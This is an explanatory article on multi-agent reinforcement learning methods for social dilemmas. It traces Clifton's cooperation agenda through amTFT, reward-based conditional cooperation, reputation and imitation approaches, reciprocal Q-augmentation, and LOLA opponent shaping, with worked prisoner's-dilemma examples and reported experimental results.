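# Learning to solve social dilemmas with multi-agent reinforcement learning

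## What problem did Clifton's agenda pose for learning agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Early deep learning work in this field mostly gave agents either a common goal, as in a team, or strictly opposed goals, as in chess. Social dilemmas fall between these cases, because each player gains by exploiting a cooperator, but all do worse if everyone does this than if everyone cooperates. Arms races and the overuse of a common resource are standard examples.

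Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, laid out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale. The agenda aims to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such failures include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Clifton worries that the losses from failed bargaining may grow with the power of the parties. AI systems may also differ from people in their ability to make commitments, modify themselves and model one another.

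Most of Clifton's agenda is theory, but Section 5.1 discusses agents that researchers can train today. Clifton wrote that nobody had a "fully general, scalable but theoretically principled" way to get such agents to cooperate. Clifton expected future systems to look quite different, but gave two reasons to experiment with current agents anyway. Parts of deep learning might survive in those future systems, and if they didn't, the experiments might still lay groundwork.

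### Why simple learners end up defecting

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network, and the agent learns by changing the network's parameters, θ. The value of the game to player 1, V₁, is the total reward that player expects, with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 1 is patient. Value depends on both players' policies because each player's rewards depend on what the other does.

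The simplest way to learn is to ignore that last fact. The agent works out which small change to its own parameters would raise its own value if the co-player stayed as it is, makes that change, and repeats:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where δ is the step size and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ₁ only. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such an agent a naive learner. The trouble is that the co-player is learning too, so the part of the world that the agent treats as fixed shifts after every step.

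The prisoner's dilemma shows what this costs. Clifton uses the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* uses the same numbers as years in prison for two suspects who can stay silent or testify. Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player 1 point more than cooperating and leaves the other player with 2 points fewer. In a single round, mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

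Repetition changes this. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet repeatedly, and each can base its moves on what happened before. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a defection gains 1 point now but loses 2 points to retaliation in the next round, a loss worth 2γ today. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when 2γ ≥ 1, that is, when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. Totals over the whole game give the same threshold, since cooperating forever is worth −1/(1 − γ) and defecting forever is worth −2γ/(1 − γ), which are equal at γ = 0.5. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, so each defection against tit-for-tat would gain 1 point and lose 1.92.

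The naive learners still defected, averaging −1.98 per round over 50 training runs, almost exactly the payoff of mutual defection. The agents had exact gradients in this experiment, so noise doesn't explain the result. They also had enough memory to play tit-for-tat, since each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The likely reason is that an untrained policy cooperates more or less at random, whatever happened last round. Against a co-player like that, defecting gains a point and provokes little or no retaliation, so both learners drift towards it. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, because once both players always defect, one who switches to cooperation gets −3 instead of −2.

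Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) also argue in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that agents need memory to reward cooperation today with cooperation tomorrow. But adding memory leaves the always-defect equilibria in place, and even in the simplest repeated game these can attract learners more strongly than the cooperative ones.

Lerer and Peysakhovich, then both at Facebook AI Research, take tit-for-tat as their model of a good strategy. It cooperates with cooperators without letting defectors exploit it for long, it does well against copies of itself, it lets cooperation resume after an accident, and a partner can easily grasp that cooperating is the best reply. Recovery is less reliable when both players use tit-for-tat, because after a single slip they punish each other in turn. Such slips also explain an apparent conflict between the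 two papers. Foerster and colleagues list tit-for-tat as an equilibrium, while Lerer and Peysakhovich deny that a pair of tit-for-tat players is one, because the best reply is to cooperate always. As long as nobody slips, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation both earn −1 a round, so neither player can gain by switching, but after a slip the constant cooperator does better.

### When cooperation is itself something to learn

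In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), an agent can cooperate by choosing a single move. Most real situations have no such move, so an agent must learn how to cooperate or defect while also learning which earns it more reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind built games of this kind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), and Clifton names them as a suitable testbed.

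To apply their definition, the researchers choose one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, play them against each other, and record the average returns. These are R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have a motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. Lerer and Peysakhovich use a stricter definition that requires that no fully cooperative pair of policies be an equilibrium, which excludes games where fear is the only motive to defect.

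In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns no points, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often in worlds with scarce apples or long removals, and much less in worlds with plentiful apples and short removals. Most of the settings that met the definition of a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

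In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius shares in the reward, which is larger for a joint capture. The researchers varied the radius and the bonus for joint captures, and raising either led to more joint hunting. The wolves either met first and then hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents themselves. Larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They attribute this to extra capacity favouring the behaviour that is harder to learn, which is aiming a beam at a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting as a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack. They compared only two network sizes, so this is weak evidence for any general law about capability, but it does count against the hope that more capable learners will automatically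 become cooperative. Agents with more stored experience to learn from defected less in both games. More patient agents defected more in both, the reverse of what the tit-for-tat calculation would suggest. In Gathering, this is probably because tagging pays off only later, when the rival is gone, so impatient agents have less incentive to do it. Patience supports cooperation only when a defection has consequences for the defector, and training didn't give these agents a partner who would reliably retaliate. All of them were naive learners, each treating the other as part of the environment.

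A second test game, the Coin Game, is closer to the IPD. Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced it. A red and a blue agent move around a grid where one red or blue coin at a time appears at a random spot. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The payoffs match the table above, where defecting gains 1 and makes the other player lose 2, but here an agent defects by walking to a coin of the other player's colour. If both agents pick up every coin they can, each averages zero, because half the coins picked up are the wrong colour and the losses cancel the gains. If each takes only its own colour, every coin picked up adds a point and neither agent loses any.

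### The framework: agree, watch, punish

In Clifton's proposal, which the agenda calls a sketch, two agents (or the people overseeing them) simulate the game in advance and bargain over which policies to deploy. The proposal has four steps.

1. The parties agree on a welfare function w(π₁, π₂), a formula that scores each pair of policies for both players together.
2. They compute the pair of policies that maximises w. These are the cooperative policies, and "cooperating" means following them.
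3. During play, each agent applies a switching rule to what it has observed so far. The rule returns "stay" or "switch", and it may look at the co-player's actions, at the agent's own rewards, or at the output of a trained detector.
4. If the rule returns "switch", the agent drops its cooperative policy for a punishment policy.

The threat in the last step enforces the agreement, but the welfare function determines its content, and there are several welfare functions to choose from. Most measure gains from a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), which is what each player expects without a deal. Clifton offers two ways to set it. One is the player's security value, the most it can guarantee itself against a hostile co-player. The other is an estimate of what it would get if both players learned independently. Both values are about −2 per round in the IPD, but they can differ in more complex games.

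Take a disagreement point of (0, 0) and three possible deals, worth (10, 2), (7, 4) and (5, 5) to the two players:

| Welfare function | What it maximises | (10, 2) | (7, 4) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V₁ + V₂ | **12** | 11 | 10 |
| Nash | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | 20 | **28** | 25 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | 2 | 4 | **5** |

Each rule picks a different deal. A fourth rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, requires the players' gains to have the same ratio as the largest gains each could get, here 10 to 5. None of the three deals has that ratio, but the players can reach it on average with a lottery that gives (10, 2) with probability 1/7 and (7, 4) with probability 6/7.

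The game doesn't determine which rule is right. The Nash rule's choice doesn't depend on the units of each player's reward, which is useful when a programmer chose those units. Under the utilitarian rule, multiplying player 2's payoffs by four moves the choice from (10, 2) to (5, 5). The utilitarian rule also ignores the disagreement point. If player 2 could get 3 without a deal, the utilitarian rule would still choose (10, 2), which leaves player 2 worse off than walking away, while the Nash rule would shift to (5, 5). Like the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is unaffected by the units, and it adds a guarantee that no player loses when there is more to share.

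Clifton notes that deep learning work at the time implicitly used the utilitarian rule. Lerer and Peysakhovich defend the rule as natural for symmetric games like theirs, and say that a designer could substitute another objective without changing the rest of their method. This works if both designers choose the same objective. An agent built to reach (10, 2) will treat a co-player aiming at (5, 5) as a defector and punish it, and the co-player will do the same, although each is cooperating by its own definition.

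### How hard to punish

Classical game theory's simple answer is grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the co-player defects once and then defecting forever. With the payoffs above, a defector gains 1 point in one round and loses 1 point in every later round, for a total discounted loss of γ/(1 − γ). This loss exceeds the gain when γ is above 0.5, so two sufficiently patient grim-trigger players have no reason to deviate. In Clifton's harsher, general version, an agent responds to a defection by switching to the policy that minimizes the highest value the co-player can achieve. Two such agents are in equilibrium if each sees the other's observations and actions, because each can then tell whether the other has defected.

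Clifton nevertheless calls grim trigger "extremely dangerous" and notes that it did poorly in early studies comparing strategies for the IPD. The equilibrium argument assumes that the punishment never happens, but a single error triggers it permanently. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, a pair of agents has about a 37% chance of still cooperating after 100 rounds. Neural networks only approximate the policies they are meant to follow, so some errors are certain. In a game with more than two moves, driving the co-player's value as low as possible may also do far more damage than ceasing to cooperate would. That is close to the outcome Clifton's agenda is meant to prevent, in which powerful systems carry out threats. Clifton suggests training more forgiving punishments in the spirit of tit-for-tat, and choosing among them at random to make the agent harder to exploit.

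### What the agenda left open

One of the questions Clifton attached to the sketch is how quickly cooperation breaks down as agents see less of each other's actions. An agent that sees only its own rewards has to work out whether low rewards come from a cheating partner or from bad luck, and a switching rule strict enough to catch every cheat will also punish partners who didn't cheat.

Private information is another problem, because the framework assumes that both sides know each other's rewards, which they need to compute the welfare function. In the example above, player 2 does better under the Nash rule by pretending to have an outside option worth 3, so the bargaining step gives players an incentive to lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton later observed in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that research on agents able to inspect each other had also neglected this problem.

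The framework also covers only two players. In a game with three players, two can make a deal that harms the third, and an agent that punishes one partner by no longer cooperating may also hurt the other. Clifton asks how cooperation could work in such games but proposes no method.

The remaining questions concern transparency. Some methods require an agent to know a lot about its co-player. Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) needs the co-player's reward function and actions, and the basic form of Foerster and colleagues' LOLA needs the parameters of the co-player's network. Clifton asks how an agent could verify this information in practice, and how much of the benefit remains if it can verify only some of it. Finally, Clifton asks how agents of unequal ability should deal with each other when each can inspect the other's workings. For example, one agent might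 have learned only which actions tend to bring reward, while the other has an accurate model of the world and can use it to plan ahead.

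## Can an agent detect defection and punish it in proportion?

Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) punishes in proportion to the offence, unlike grim trigger. The agent estimates how much the co-player gained by defecting, imposes a somewhat larger loss, and then goes back to cooperating.

### How amTFT works

Before meeting a co-player, the agent trains by self-play under two reward schemes. It learns cooperative policies when both copies receive the sum of the two players' rewards (the utilitarian welfare function), and selfish policies when each copy receives only its own reward. Cooperative training is easier because it amounts to a single learner controlling both players and maximising one score. Selfish self-play is not guaranteed to converge in general, so the method has to assume that it does.

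The agent starts with the cooperative policy and checks every move the co-player makes. For each move it calculates a debit, which estimates how much the co-player gained by departing from the cooperative policy. If the move is the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, the debit is zero. Otherwise, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of these simulations, called rollouts, begin with the co-player's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and in all of them both players cooperate from then on. The debit is the co-player's average reward in the rollouts that begin with the actual move, minus its average reward in the others.

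The agent keeps a running total of the debits, W. When W passes a threshold T, the agent plays its selfish policy for k turns, resets W to zero and returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that

V₂(both cooperate throughout) − V₂(both play selfishly for k turns, then cooperate) > α · W,

where V₂ is the co-player's value and α is a number above 1. In words, the co-player's loss from the punishment must exceed α times its gain.

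In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) with the payoffs used earlier, a discount factor of 0.96, α = 1.5 and T = 0, the co-player gains 1 point by defecting on a cooperator and loses 1 point in each punished turn. One punished turn is less than the required loss of 1.5, but two give a loss of 1 + 0.96 = 1.96, so k = 2. The punishment starts a turn after the defection, so when the co-player decides whether to defect, the discounted loss is 0.96 × 1.96, or about 1.88. Because of this delay, α needs to be at least 1/0.96, or about 1.04, rather than just above 1.

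A co-player that defects in every round then receives 0, −2, −2 repeatedly, averaging −1.33 instead of the −1 it would get by cooperating. The amTFT agent averages −2.33 against it, slightly worse than the −2 it would get by always defecting, because it offers cooperation again after each punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after every punishment to make these offers rarer.

A higher T keeps small estimation errors from triggering punishment, but lets the co-player gain more from defection without being punished. A higher α makes the co-player lose more when it defects, but also makes false alarms more harmful.

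Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the incentive works when the agent knows all policies and values exactly. Let d\* be the most that a co-player can gain, in any state, from one departure from the cooperative policy. Suppose that in every state the co-player would lose more than d\*/γ if both players switched permanently from cooperation to selfish play. Then the co-player does best by cooperating whenever the agent cooperates and playing selfishly whenever the agent punishes. The proof considers one deviation at a time. If the co-player would lose more than d\*/γ from permanent selfish play, it would also lose more than d\*/γ from some finite number of selfish turns. Delaying that loss by one turn multiplies it by γ, which still leaves it larger than d\*. In the IPD above, d\* is 1 and the permanent loss is 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25, so the condition holds easily, since d\*/γ is only about 1.04.

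The theorem also assumes that the selfish policy is the co-player's best reply during a punishment of any length, and that all cooperative policies are interchangeable and split the total payoff in the same way. The second assumption excludes agents with different ideas of fair cooperation.

The theorem also covers only one amTFT agent facing a co-player that knows exactly what the agent is doing. Two amTFT agents are less forgiving than the theorem suggests, because the published algorithm can punish a co-player for punishing. In the IPD example, a single slip would start an endless cycle of mutual punishment. Setting T above 1 would stop one slip from starting the cycle.

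### Why it matters to judge value and not moves

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in the Coin Game, playing 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. They used three measures. Self-match is what a strategy earns against itself. Safety is what it earns against a selfish agent, minus what a selfish agent earns against another selfish agent, so a strategy that is exploited scores below zero. The incentive to cooperate is how much more a co-player earns by always cooperating with the strategy than by always defecting against it.

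| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Against amTFT, a cooperator earned 65 and a selfish agent earned 32. A selfish agent earned 109 against an unconditional cooperator.

The Grim agent had the same kind of trained policies as amTFT, but it switched permanently to selfish play as soon as the co-player made a move that Grim's own cooperative policy wouldn't have made. It ended up playing almost exactly like a pure defector, even against itself. An agent can usually reach a coin by several equally good routes, and Grim treats an unexpected route as defection. amTFT ignores such differences because the rollouts show that the co-player gained nothing from them.

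Clifton's agenda blurs this distinction. In its example of an amTFT-style switching rule, the agent switches whenever the co-player's move differs from the one the cooperative policy would choose. Grim uses the same test, so a literal implementation would produce the same false alarms.

The second test was a version of the Atari game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the other loses 2. Agents learned from pixels, and cooperative ones learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. When each strategy played against itself, amTFT averaged −2, unconditional cooperators −1, and selfish agents and Grim both −7. A partner's incentive to cooperate was 2.5 when playing amTFT and −14 when playing unconditional cooperators.

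The defectors in these tournaments had never trained against amTFT, so they might have missed some way to exploit it. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore trained new agents from scratch in the Coin Game, each against one fixed strategy. The agents learned to grab every coin when facing an unconditional cooperator or a selfish agent, but learned to cooperate when facing amTFT, and both players earned more as a result. This is better evidence than the tournaments that amTFT is safe from exploitation, because the learner could search for a way to cheat. The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment in Pong, where training became unstable once they made the learner patient enough for the punishment to matter.

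Besides the co-player's reward function and moves, amTFT requires the full state of the game and an accurate simulator for the rollouts. A network that predicts the debit directly could replace the simulator, but its errors add up from turn to turn. Cooperative training also includes no examples of what happens after a player takes the other player's coin, so Lerer and Peysakhovich added a second stage of training on a mixture of cooperative, selfish and random play. The resulting network could sustain cooperation in the Coin Game, though less efficiently than rollouts.

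### What if the agent can't see the co-player's moves?

The same two researchers also tried the opposite approach, in which the agent ignores the co-player's moves and looks only at its own rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, train the cooperative and selfish policies as before, so they still need both reward functions in training. During play, the agent cooperates as long as its average reward stays above

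T = (1 − α) · (its average when both cooperate) + α · (its average when it cooperates and the other defects),

where α, now between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the IPD with α = 0.25, T is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−3) = −1.5. If the average falls below that, the agent plays selfishly until it recovers. A co-player can speed this up by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

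The agent has two proven long-run guarantees. If the co-player always cooperates, both players earn the average reward of mutual cooperation. If the co-player keeps the agent's long-run average reward below the threshold T, the co-player earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof requires that long-run average rewards don't depend on where the game starts, which excludes games where one early defection does permanent damage.

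The second guarantee also lets a co-player profit from occasional defection. In the example above, a co-player that defects in just under a quarter of rounds keeps the agent's average above −1.5, so it is never punished, and it earns almost −0.75 per round instead of the −1 it would earn by always cooperating. amTFT is stricter, because small debits add up until they pass the threshold. Lower values of α reduce this advantage but cause more false alarms.

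Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the method in Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other agent. They set α to 0.05 and used simulated games to calculate a threshold for each turn, allowing for bad luck. Their agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from exploiting them fully.

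A comparison in Pong shows the disadvantage to the agent of ignoring moves. In ordinary Pong, a player who concedes a point always loses 2 points. In Risky Pong, the player loses 20 points with probability 0.1, so the expected loss is the same but the rewards are much noisier.

| Game | Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Consequentialist | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
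| Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Consequentialist | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler method did slightly better than amTFT on all three measures. In Risky Pong, it no longer made cooperation worthwhile over games of 1,000 steps. A defector can score several times before the agent loses anything, and until then the agent, which judges only by rewards, has no evidence of defection. This partly answers Clifton's question about how cooperation deteriorates as agents see less of each other. An agent that sees only its own rewards can still enforce cooperation, but it needs longer games, and noisier rewards require still longer ones.

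An intermediate option is to infer how cooperative the co-player is from the state of the game. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained a neural network to do this without seeing the co-player's moves or rewards directly. The network learned to distinguish recordings of a fully cooperative policy from recordings of a fully defecting one. When it was tested on blends of the two, its output rose almost linearly with the true degree of cooperation. During play, the agent blends its own cooperative and defecting policies to be slightly more cooperative than it estimates the co-player to be. This loses the agent little reward against a defector, but lets two wary agents gradually build up to full cooperation. In two grid games, one of them Gathering, pairs of these agents did so even when both began by defecting.

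Wang and colleagues also tested the agent against a co-player that alternated between cooperating and defecting. The agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. Detection got worse when the co-player switched quickly, because the agent needed several episodes to notice each change. This was an easy test, since the co-player used the same two policies that had trained the detector. In Gathering, the detector relies mainly on how often the co-player fires its beam, so it might mistake an unfamiliar co-player that exploited the agent in some other way for a cooperator. The method also doesn't estimate how much the co-player gained by defecting, so it can't guarantee that the co-player loses more from the agent's response than it gained.

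### What if there are more than two players?

In a larger group that shares a river or a fishery, an agent that stops cooperating also hurts everyone who behaved well.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, accept this collective punishment and use it to influence a single selfish learner. They group it with four "imitators", which get an extra reward for matching how nice the selfish learner is. An action's niceness is how much it raises or lowers the imitator's own expected reward, which the imitators learn to estimate during training. If the selfish learner behaves badly, the imitators soon do too, and the selfish learner gets less reward along with everyone else.

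The experiments used two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone does the unpaid work of clearing waste from a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. In both games, groups with imitators collected far more apples than groups of selfish agents. In Cleanup, the selfish learner periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators followed. But when the imitators were replaced with copies of the now-cooperative learner and training continued, cooperation quickly collapsed. The learner had adapted to the consequences of selfishness, and it became selfish again when those consequences were removed.

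Eccles and colleagues found that amTFT did better in the Coin Game, probably because its sharp switches are easier for a co-player to learn from than gradual imitation. They argue that amTFT would be hard to use in games like Cleanup because it needs a simulator, has only two levels of cooperation, and relies on a unique cooperative policy. Cleanup has no such policy, since the group can do equally well with different members cleaning. Their own method needs all players to have the same actions, observations and payoffs, because each imitator uses a network trained on the selfish learner's behaviour to judge its own.

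Another approach is to aim the punishment at particular players. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) extends amTFT to four players, each of whom can choose whom to help. In the hardest case, the players form a circle in which each can help only the next one, so nobody can repay a favour directly. Ordinary tit-for-tat agents earned an average group reward of 0.06 per step there, barely above the 0.02 of selfish agents. When each agent kept a map of who helps whom and looked for closed loops of cooperation, the group reward rose to 0.65, close to the 0.68 of unconditional cooperators.

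The agents had trouble detecting defection. When told who was helping whom, they were safe against defectors and gave others a reason to cooperate, but when they had to work it out from the moves they saw, they became about as exploitable as unconditional cooperators. The amount of training needed also grows exponentially with the number of players, because each agent needs a separate policy for every combination of players it might help.

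People in large groups often deal with defectors through reputation. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do the same in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, COOPER, places ten agents in a social network and pairs them at random to play. Each agent scores all the others between −1 and 1, updates the scores from its own encounters, and shares them with its neighbours. The agents learn how to assign scores and act on them from the rewards of the game, without being told what a good score means. An added training term pulls their opinions towards their neighbours'. Because the games are played in pairs, an agent can refuse to cooperate with a known defector without hurting anyone else.

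COOPER's main test was a donation game, in which one player can pay a small cost to give the other a larger benefit. Its agents cooperated more than the baseline methods' agents on every type of network tested. Cooperation dropped sharply when gossip was removed. It never appeared when direct experience was removed, because the gossip then had no factual basis. In the Coin Game, the improvement over the baselines was only moderate.

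The agents didn't always learn a norm of rewarding good behaviour. In fully connected groups, they tended to defect on partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had previously defected on, which looks more like taking turns. When Song and colleagues put one COOPER agent into a mixed population, it cooperated slightly less with unconditional cooperators than with agents that took its reputation into account.

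### Learning both policies from one's own reward

All the two-player methods above use the co-player's rewards to train the cooperative policy. A method from October 2026 removes this requirement. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, have the agent estimate the co-player's interests by imagining that the two have swapped places. The agent learns a function Q(a, b), its expected future reward when it plays a and the co-player plays b. It also learns to predict the co-player's reply, b̂, to each of its own moves. It then forms two new functions:

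Q_C(a, b) = Q(a, b) + α · Q(b̂, a)

Q_D(a, b) = Q(a, b) − α · Q(b̂, a)

The added term is what the agent would expect in the co-player's position. Maximising Q_C produces a cooperative policy, and maximising Q_D produces a hostile one. The method assumes that the two players have the same moves and face the same kind of game, though the exact payoffs can differ. The agent must also see the full state and the co-player's moves.

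To decide when to punish, the agent keeps a running sum G, which it updates each turn:

G ← max(0, G + δ).

Here δ is how much worse the co-player's move was, measured by Q_C, than the agent would expect if the co-player followed the agent's own cooperative policy. When G passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for K turns, resets G to zero and cooperates again. Because G can't fall below zero, a co-player can't use earlier good behaviour to offset later defections, as it could against an agent that judges by its average reward.

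Morri and colleagues paired the agent with one that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In their version of the IPD, mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points per round and mutual defection gives 2. Two PPO agents ended at 2. An agent that always maximised Q_C was exploited, earning 0.7 to PPO's 3.7. When the agent switched between its two policies, it and the PPO agent together reached 5.99, whether it had trained in advance or learned both policies while playing against PPO. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where players gain by slightly undercutting each other and the maximum is 20, the pair reached 19.3 with advance training and 16.8 without it. Two PPO agents averaged 14.

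These results come with less proportionate punishment. In amTFT, the length of a punishment depends on what the co-player gained, but here the designer fixes it at K turns in advance. The punishment is also harsher, because the agent gives up some of its own reward to lower the co-player's, whereas an amTFT agent only stops cooperating. This is closer to the kind of punishment Clifton warned about, although it ends after K turns.

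Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can also zap each other out of action for five rounds. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps while training against a PPO agent, compared with 11,000 when cooperative agents played each other. The PPO agent cleaned more, but total reward averaged 16, compared with 18 for an agent that always cooperated and 14 for two PPO agents. With only five runs, these differences could be due to chance. Morri and colleagues conclude that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work. They restrict the method to two players because with more players it isn't always clear who defected or whom the punishment will hit.

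## Can an agent steer what its co-player learns?

With amTFT, the designer decides in advance that the agent will reciprocate, and how. With opponent shaping, the agent learns whether and how to reciprocate. It is trained to maximise only its own reward, but it takes into account how its behaviour affects what the co-player learns. Foerster and colleagues brought this idea to deep reinforcement learning with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness).

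### How LOLA works

Where a naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), a LOLA agent tries to raise its value after the co-player's next learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, so Δθ₂ is the step that a naive co-player would take, and η is the learning rate that agent 1 assumes for it. For a small step, a first-order expansion gives

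V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The last term is what agent 1 gains or loses from the co-player's step. Agent 1 can influence it, because the co-player's step depends on how agent 1 behaves. Taking the gradient with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA rule:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · [∇₁V₁ + η · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂].

This is the naive learner's rule plus the term that begins with η. In that term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much each change in the co-player would benefit agent 1. The matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's behaviour would redirect the co-player's learning. Their product points towards behaviour that teaches the co-player to do what benefits agent 1, and η scales it by how fast agent 1 expects the co-player to learn. ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues ignore that dependence when they take the gradient.

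### A small example

The following illustration uses the IPD with the payoffs given earlier. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p if agent 2 has just cooperated, and never if agent 2 has just defected, so p = 1 amounts to tit-for-tat. In the long run, agent 1 cooperates in a fraction pq of the rounds. Each act of cooperation costs the cooperator 1 point and gives the other player 2, so the average payoffs are

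V₁ = −2 − pq + 2q
V₂ = −2 − q + 2pq.

Agent 2's gradient is 2p − 1, so it learns to cooperate more whenever p is above 0.5. A naive agent 1 has a gradient of −q. It lowers p, because returning a favour reduces its payoff and, with q fixed, brings nothing back. Once p is below 0.5, agent 2 lowers q as well, and both end up defecting. Merely predicting agent 2's next step and replying to it wouldn't help agent 1, because its gradient would then be minus the predicted q, which is still never positive.

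For LOLA, ∇₂V₁ is 2 − p and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is 2, so agent 1's gradient becomes

−q + 2η(2 − p).

Suppose q has reached 1. If η is 0.5 or more, the gradient is positive for every p below 1, so agent 1 learns to reciprocate fully and both agents get −1. If η is 0.35, p stops at about 0.57. Agent 1 then gets −0.57, which is better than the −1 from mutual cooperation, while agent 2 gets −1.86. Agent 2 keeps cooperating because constant defection would give it −2.

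This second outcome is extortion. Measured from the −2 of mutual defection, agent 1 gains 1.43 and agent 2 gains 0.14, a ratio of ten to one. Agent 2 can't improve the ratio by changing when it cooperates, because agent 1 always reciprocates the same share of agent 2's cooperative moves. Agent 2 can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, which raises agent 1's payoff ten times as much. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered such strategies in 2012. They proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts.

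Extortion can work on people too. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

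### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA with exact gradients in the IPD. Pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81% and averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of naive learners played it with a probability of 20.8% and averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA's figures fell to 66.4% and −1.17. LOLA also had the highest average return in an IPD tournament against older learning algorithms.

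In the Coin Game, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read the parameters of the co-player's network, and about 60% of the time when they had to infer those parameters from the co-player's moves.

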